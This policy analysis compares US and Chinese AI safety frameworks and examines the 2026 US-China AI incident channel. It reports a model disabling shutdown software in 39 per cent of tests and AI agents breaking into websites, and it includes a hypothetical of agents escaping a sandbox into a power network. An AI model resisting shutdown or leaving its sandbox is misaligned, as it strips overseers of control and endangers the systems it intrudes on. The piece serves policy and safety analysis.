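The American policies usually define danger by what a model lets people do, whereas DeepSeek's levels depend on what other models can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model's biological risk as "High" if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. That baseline doesn't move when a rival releases a stronger model. But OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without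 comparable safeguards, so competition can weaken the American promises too. DeepSeek's red lines could work as fixed limits if the company defined them clearly and published them.

American practice is ahead on outside checks, although much of it is voluntary. Li of Fangcun AI told the Global Times that OpenAI and Anthropic work with external safety organisations to evaluate their models. METR, which publishes a template for frontier safety policies, goes further by calling for independent verification of high-stakes decisions. Under its template, developers also protect unreleased weights from theft, which DeepSeek would need to do if it began withholding models.

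California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, and METR (2025) added material from that law to a later version of its template. Press accounts of DeepSeek's policy do not mention any required outside testing. Fangcun tested DeepSeek's October model through the public API and found that the model disabled shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests where it had received a shutdown warning. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, free computing or special access.

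Withholding weights would not stop tests like that one, but it would end the closer scrutiny that open models allow. Chinese AI could become safer from hackers but harder for the public to check, unless developers publish more of their own results or invite outside testers.

Voluntary policies have not made companies in either country disclose incidents reliably. OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in only after the victim had announced it. The Chinese commitments of 2024 included openness about a model's abilities and limits but, as Singer describes them, not publishing reports of incidents. The descriptions of the agent pact and DeepSeek's policy contain no such promise either.

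The legal consequences of a broken promise differ most. SB 53 lets California penalise a large developer that violates its own published framework. The developer may rewrite the framework but must publish any important change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

China has no known comparable penalty for breaking the 2024 commitments, the agent pact or DeepSeek's policy. If the export ban takes effect, the government could punish a company for releasing a forbidden model, even if the company's own policy allowed the release. But if DeepSeek published an L3 model without first establishing a safety margin, the main sign of the broken promise would be a gap in its internal records, which only an insider or an inspector could discover.

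## What can the China and United States incident channel do?

OpenAI's agents got into websites in the United States and abroad, including an Australian government data portal. If an American company's agents entered a Chinese network in the same way, or a Chinese company's agents entered an American one, the victim could easily mistake it for an attack by the other state. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which might help them avoid that mistake. By late November neither was known to have announced that the channel was working.

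### The September agreement

The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. Their passages on AI are nearly identical, except that they use different names for the technology. The American wording below comes from the reprint in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

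| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention of such an agreement |

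The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the name. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept its own term.

This is mostly a difference in labels, but it could cause trouble in a more detailed agreement. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean AI more intelligent than humans, as Zeng Yi did in his article for Party officials. By that definition, no "SI incident" has happened. A list of examples that both governments accept would remove the ambiguity.

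The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead it and had already held a first session, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement relayed in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The statement covers negotiations between 20 and 23 September, so the exchange promised for November would have been the second session.

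At a press conference on 28 September, a foreign journalist suggested that a narrow mechanism for safety warnings was closer to American thinking than to China's usual preference for broad international rules. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, replied that China still wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and was willing to keep talking to the United States.

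### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

Bessent described his plans for the dialogue in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also mentioned a direct channel for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reported that he did not say whether the channel was operational.

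Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports a narrower version from him, that no *major* military operation should start without a human being involved. The broader version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the narrower one might only require a general to approve the campaign.

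The Chinese account is more general. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff (2026), Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", a phrase he had already used in July. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the foreign ministry's account either. So the evidence for the military understanding is Bessent's statement, although China is not known to have denied it.

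Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a White House press conference, Frudd (2026) reported in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. The article appeared in the Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government. Neither government has explained how the understanding on military AI would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

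It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the September wording to mean the Shenzhen summit. The leaders discussed AI there, so on that reading they kept the promise. But the commerce ministry had described a separate dialogue led by He and Bessent, which is not publicly known to have met in November. Bessent was in Shenzhen, so he may have held a session without announcing it.

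There is also no public evidence that the channel is working. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

### What would it need?

The governments have to decide what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether it meant a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. Domestic law is little help because California counts mainly deaths and catastrophes, while China grades damage to networks. The best definition at first would probably be a narrow one, such as an AI agent acting in the other country's network without its operator's permission. Engineers could often recognise such a case before anyone knew how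 much damage it had done.

Each side also needs people who can answer at any hour. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so midday in one capital is around midnight in the other. Bessent and He have the standing to negotiate, but neither would know whether an intruder came from an AI laboratory. A duty officer would need technical staff, a list of contacts at the main developers, and permission to share basic facts without waiting for a minister.

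Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify for a call or what each government would tell the other. In earlier talks the two sides discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that reach the level of national security, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). That threshold would prevent a flood of trivial calls, but it would also exclude early warnings, such as the unauthorised message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May. The two governments could require a call when a company's agents enter the other country's critical infrastructure and make it optional in less serious cases.

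Some Chinese experts want such rules too. Li Yan, who directs the technology and cybersecurity institute at a leading Chinese foreign policy think tank, proposed in an article for HK01 that the two countries set up risk warnings and incident notifications and agree on red lines for dangerous behaviour.

A warning is of limited use if the other side can't check it, so the caller could provide server addresses, times and extracts from the agents' logs for the victim to compare with its own records. Hugging Face and OpenAI matched their evidence similarly in July.

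But logs can also reveal trade secrets and unrepaired flaws, so the caller needs some protection. The receiving government's hackers might exploit a flaw, or its politicians might use the admission against the caller. On the day he praised the military understanding, Bessent also said that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models", according to Frudd. That claim is hard to reconcile with the break-ins by American companies' agents that summer. A Chinese official who heard Bessent could reasonably expect a confidential warning about a Chinese model to be used to argue for more trade restrictions.

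Pilots may also fear that what they report will be used against them, so NASA's reporting scheme for pilots separates reports from punishment. The Chinese and US governments could similarly promise to use shared information only to contain the incident, though neither could enforce the other's promise.

### A break-in at a power company

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, raised the central problem in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November, before the Shenzhen summit. He wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". He considered a hotline a step in the right direction.

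Suppose an American developer is testing agents on hacking tasks. Some of the agents leave the sandbox, move through several outside servers and enter the control network of a power company in southern China. The company discovers them at nine in the morning. If the incident is major, under China's reporting deadlines CAC and the Ministry of Public Security should know by half past ten, when it is still the previous evening in Washington.

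Chinese investigators can see stolen passwords, rented American servers and hundreds of sessions running at once, but they can't tell from this who is responsible. The speed suggests AI, which state hackers also use. Anthropic said in November 2025 that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model to automate most of a spying campaign. Even if investigators identified the model, they still wouldn't know who was running it, especially if it has open weights that anyone can use.

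The investigators might notice that the agents are searching for answers to a test and haven't touched the power controls, which suggests an accident. But an intruder preparing for a later attack would also leave the controls alone, and Chinese officials already have reasons to suspect a deliberate American intrusion. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused America's National Security Agency of attacking the centre that keeps China's official time.

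A Chinese duty officer now calls Washington. The American officer can say immediately that the US government did not order the intrusion, but a government that had ordered it would say the same. To be convincing, the Americans have to find the developer. They could then announce the exact minute when the developer will shut down its agents, and the power company's engineers could watch the sessions end.

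That would stop the damage and show that the caller had reached whoever controlled the agents. It would not show that the intrusion was accidental, since a government can also call off its own hackers. The developer's instructions to the agents and a long log showing them drifting from the test into the power network would be better evidence. Forging a log to match the victim's own records would be difficult in a few hours.

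A warning is more credible if the developer notices the problem first and Washington calls before the power company has found anything, because few attackers announce themselves. If a large city has already lost power, China's leaders may feel they have to respond before any logs arrive. The channel can't remove that pressure, but a promise to shut the agents down within the hour would give the leaders a reason to wait.

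The Shenzhen understanding, if it is real, could help the channel work, because a person who has to approve a counterattack can take a phone call first. The channel would be useless if an automated system struck back within seconds.

### Would either government know in time?

Washington might well learn of the break-in from Beijing. No general federal law requires an American developer to report it, and California's deadlines are too long to help. The developer may not know about it either. OpenAI took about a week to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face. Even the 48-hour limit House Democrats have requested would be too long for the power company.

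American officials could still phone the handful of companies with agents this capable and ask them to check. They might get an answer within hours if the companies keep good logs and have someone on duty. A federal rule requiring developers to alert one office immediately when their agents enter a foreign network would probably help the channel more than anything Washington can negotiate with Beijing.

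If a Chinese company's AI agents entered an American water utility, Beijing might learn of it before Washington did. A cautious Chinese developer would probably report to CAC within hours, even without a clear duty to. That early warning would be useful only if CAC passed it to whoever answers the channel and the leadership were willing to admit the problem.

Beijing would also find it harder to reassure Washington. In February 2024, American security agencies said that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had hidden in American energy, water and transport networks so they could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it. An American official who found a Chinese AI agent in a water utility's network would suspect Volt Typhoon first, and a confidential statement from CAC would not remove that suspicion on its own.

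Secrecy does little harm in the first hours, because nobody could publish a reliable account that quickly. It matters more in the following weeks. METR and Redwood's public report, for example, let outsiders check OpenAI's explanation. A Chinese company would find it much harder to publish such a report, so American officials might remain suspicious even if Beijing had told them the truth in the first call. Beijing could reduce this disadvantage by letting outside experts examine the logs.

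### Hotlines that nobody answered

Earlier emergency telephone lines between the two countries have a poor record in crises. The presidents got a direct link in 1998. The following May, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, killing three people. The United States called it a mistake, but President Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call for several days. In April 2001, an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and American diplomats spent hours trying to find a senior Chinese official who would speak to them.

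The two defence ministries agreed to set up their own phone line in 2008. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the defence ministers. China refused, and its defence ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

In each of these cases, communication failed because Chinese officials were unwilling or not authorised to talk while the leadership decided how to respond, not because of the equipment. China considered itself the injured party each time, and the break-in at the power company would put Chinese officials in the same position. The channel might therefore work worst when American agents have caused damage in China, which is also when Washington would most need to explain itself.

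Angry officials may have a more practical reason to answer a call about an AI accident than they had in those crises. AI agents may still be moving through the victim's network, and the caller may be able to stop them. In the earlier crises, the bomb had already fallen and the balloon was already down, so a call could offer little more than an explanation.

Talks about AI have been fragile too. According to World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, an earlier government dialogue on AI met only once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China's foreign ministry led one side, and the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the other. Two years later, at their Beijing summit, Trump and Xi agreed to resume government talks. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that Bessent was then mainly concerned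 with keeping the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups.

The first round of diplomacy produced one clear result in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement was much narrower than what Bessent described after Shenzhen, but both governments published it. It contained no means of verification, so it is mainly useful as a public commitment that either side can hold the other to.

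Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the United States and China need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. Some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, whose operators kept in regular contact by sending test messages every hour. Regular drills would at least show whether anyone in Beijing or Washington answers at night.

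### Is a modest channel worth having?

Both governments would lose if they mistook an accident for an attack, and staffing the channel with a few duty officers would cost almost nothing by comparison. The channel is therefore worth having even if the two governments neither trust each other nor slow AI development. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough at the September summit but valued the working groups it created, which could stop disputes from escalating. Even an unanswered call would leave a record that one side had tried to warn the other.

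Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow such talks. But he considers anything like an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, is more doubtful about summits in general. He says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that the Shenzhen meeting will not change America's choice to compete strategically with China.

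Both can be right and the channel can still be useful, because countries need warnings most when they compete. A more serious objection is that the channel could make officials overconfident. They might tolerate riskier tests because they expect to explain any accident afterwards, or they might believe a false reassurance from a government that is attacking them. The risk of false reassurance is a good reason to insist on evidence that the victim can check.

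The dispute over chips threatens the channel more directly. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. China is therefore supposed to trust Bessent with news of its AI accidents while he helps decide which chips its companies may use.

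China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January. The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, so it could stop if those talks stop. China has suspended safety talks over an unrelated dispute before. In August 2022, it cancelled several military exchanges with the United States, including talks meant to prevent accidents at sea, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Moving the incident channel to technical agencies, with a written promise to keep it open during trade disputes, would make a similar suspension less likely.
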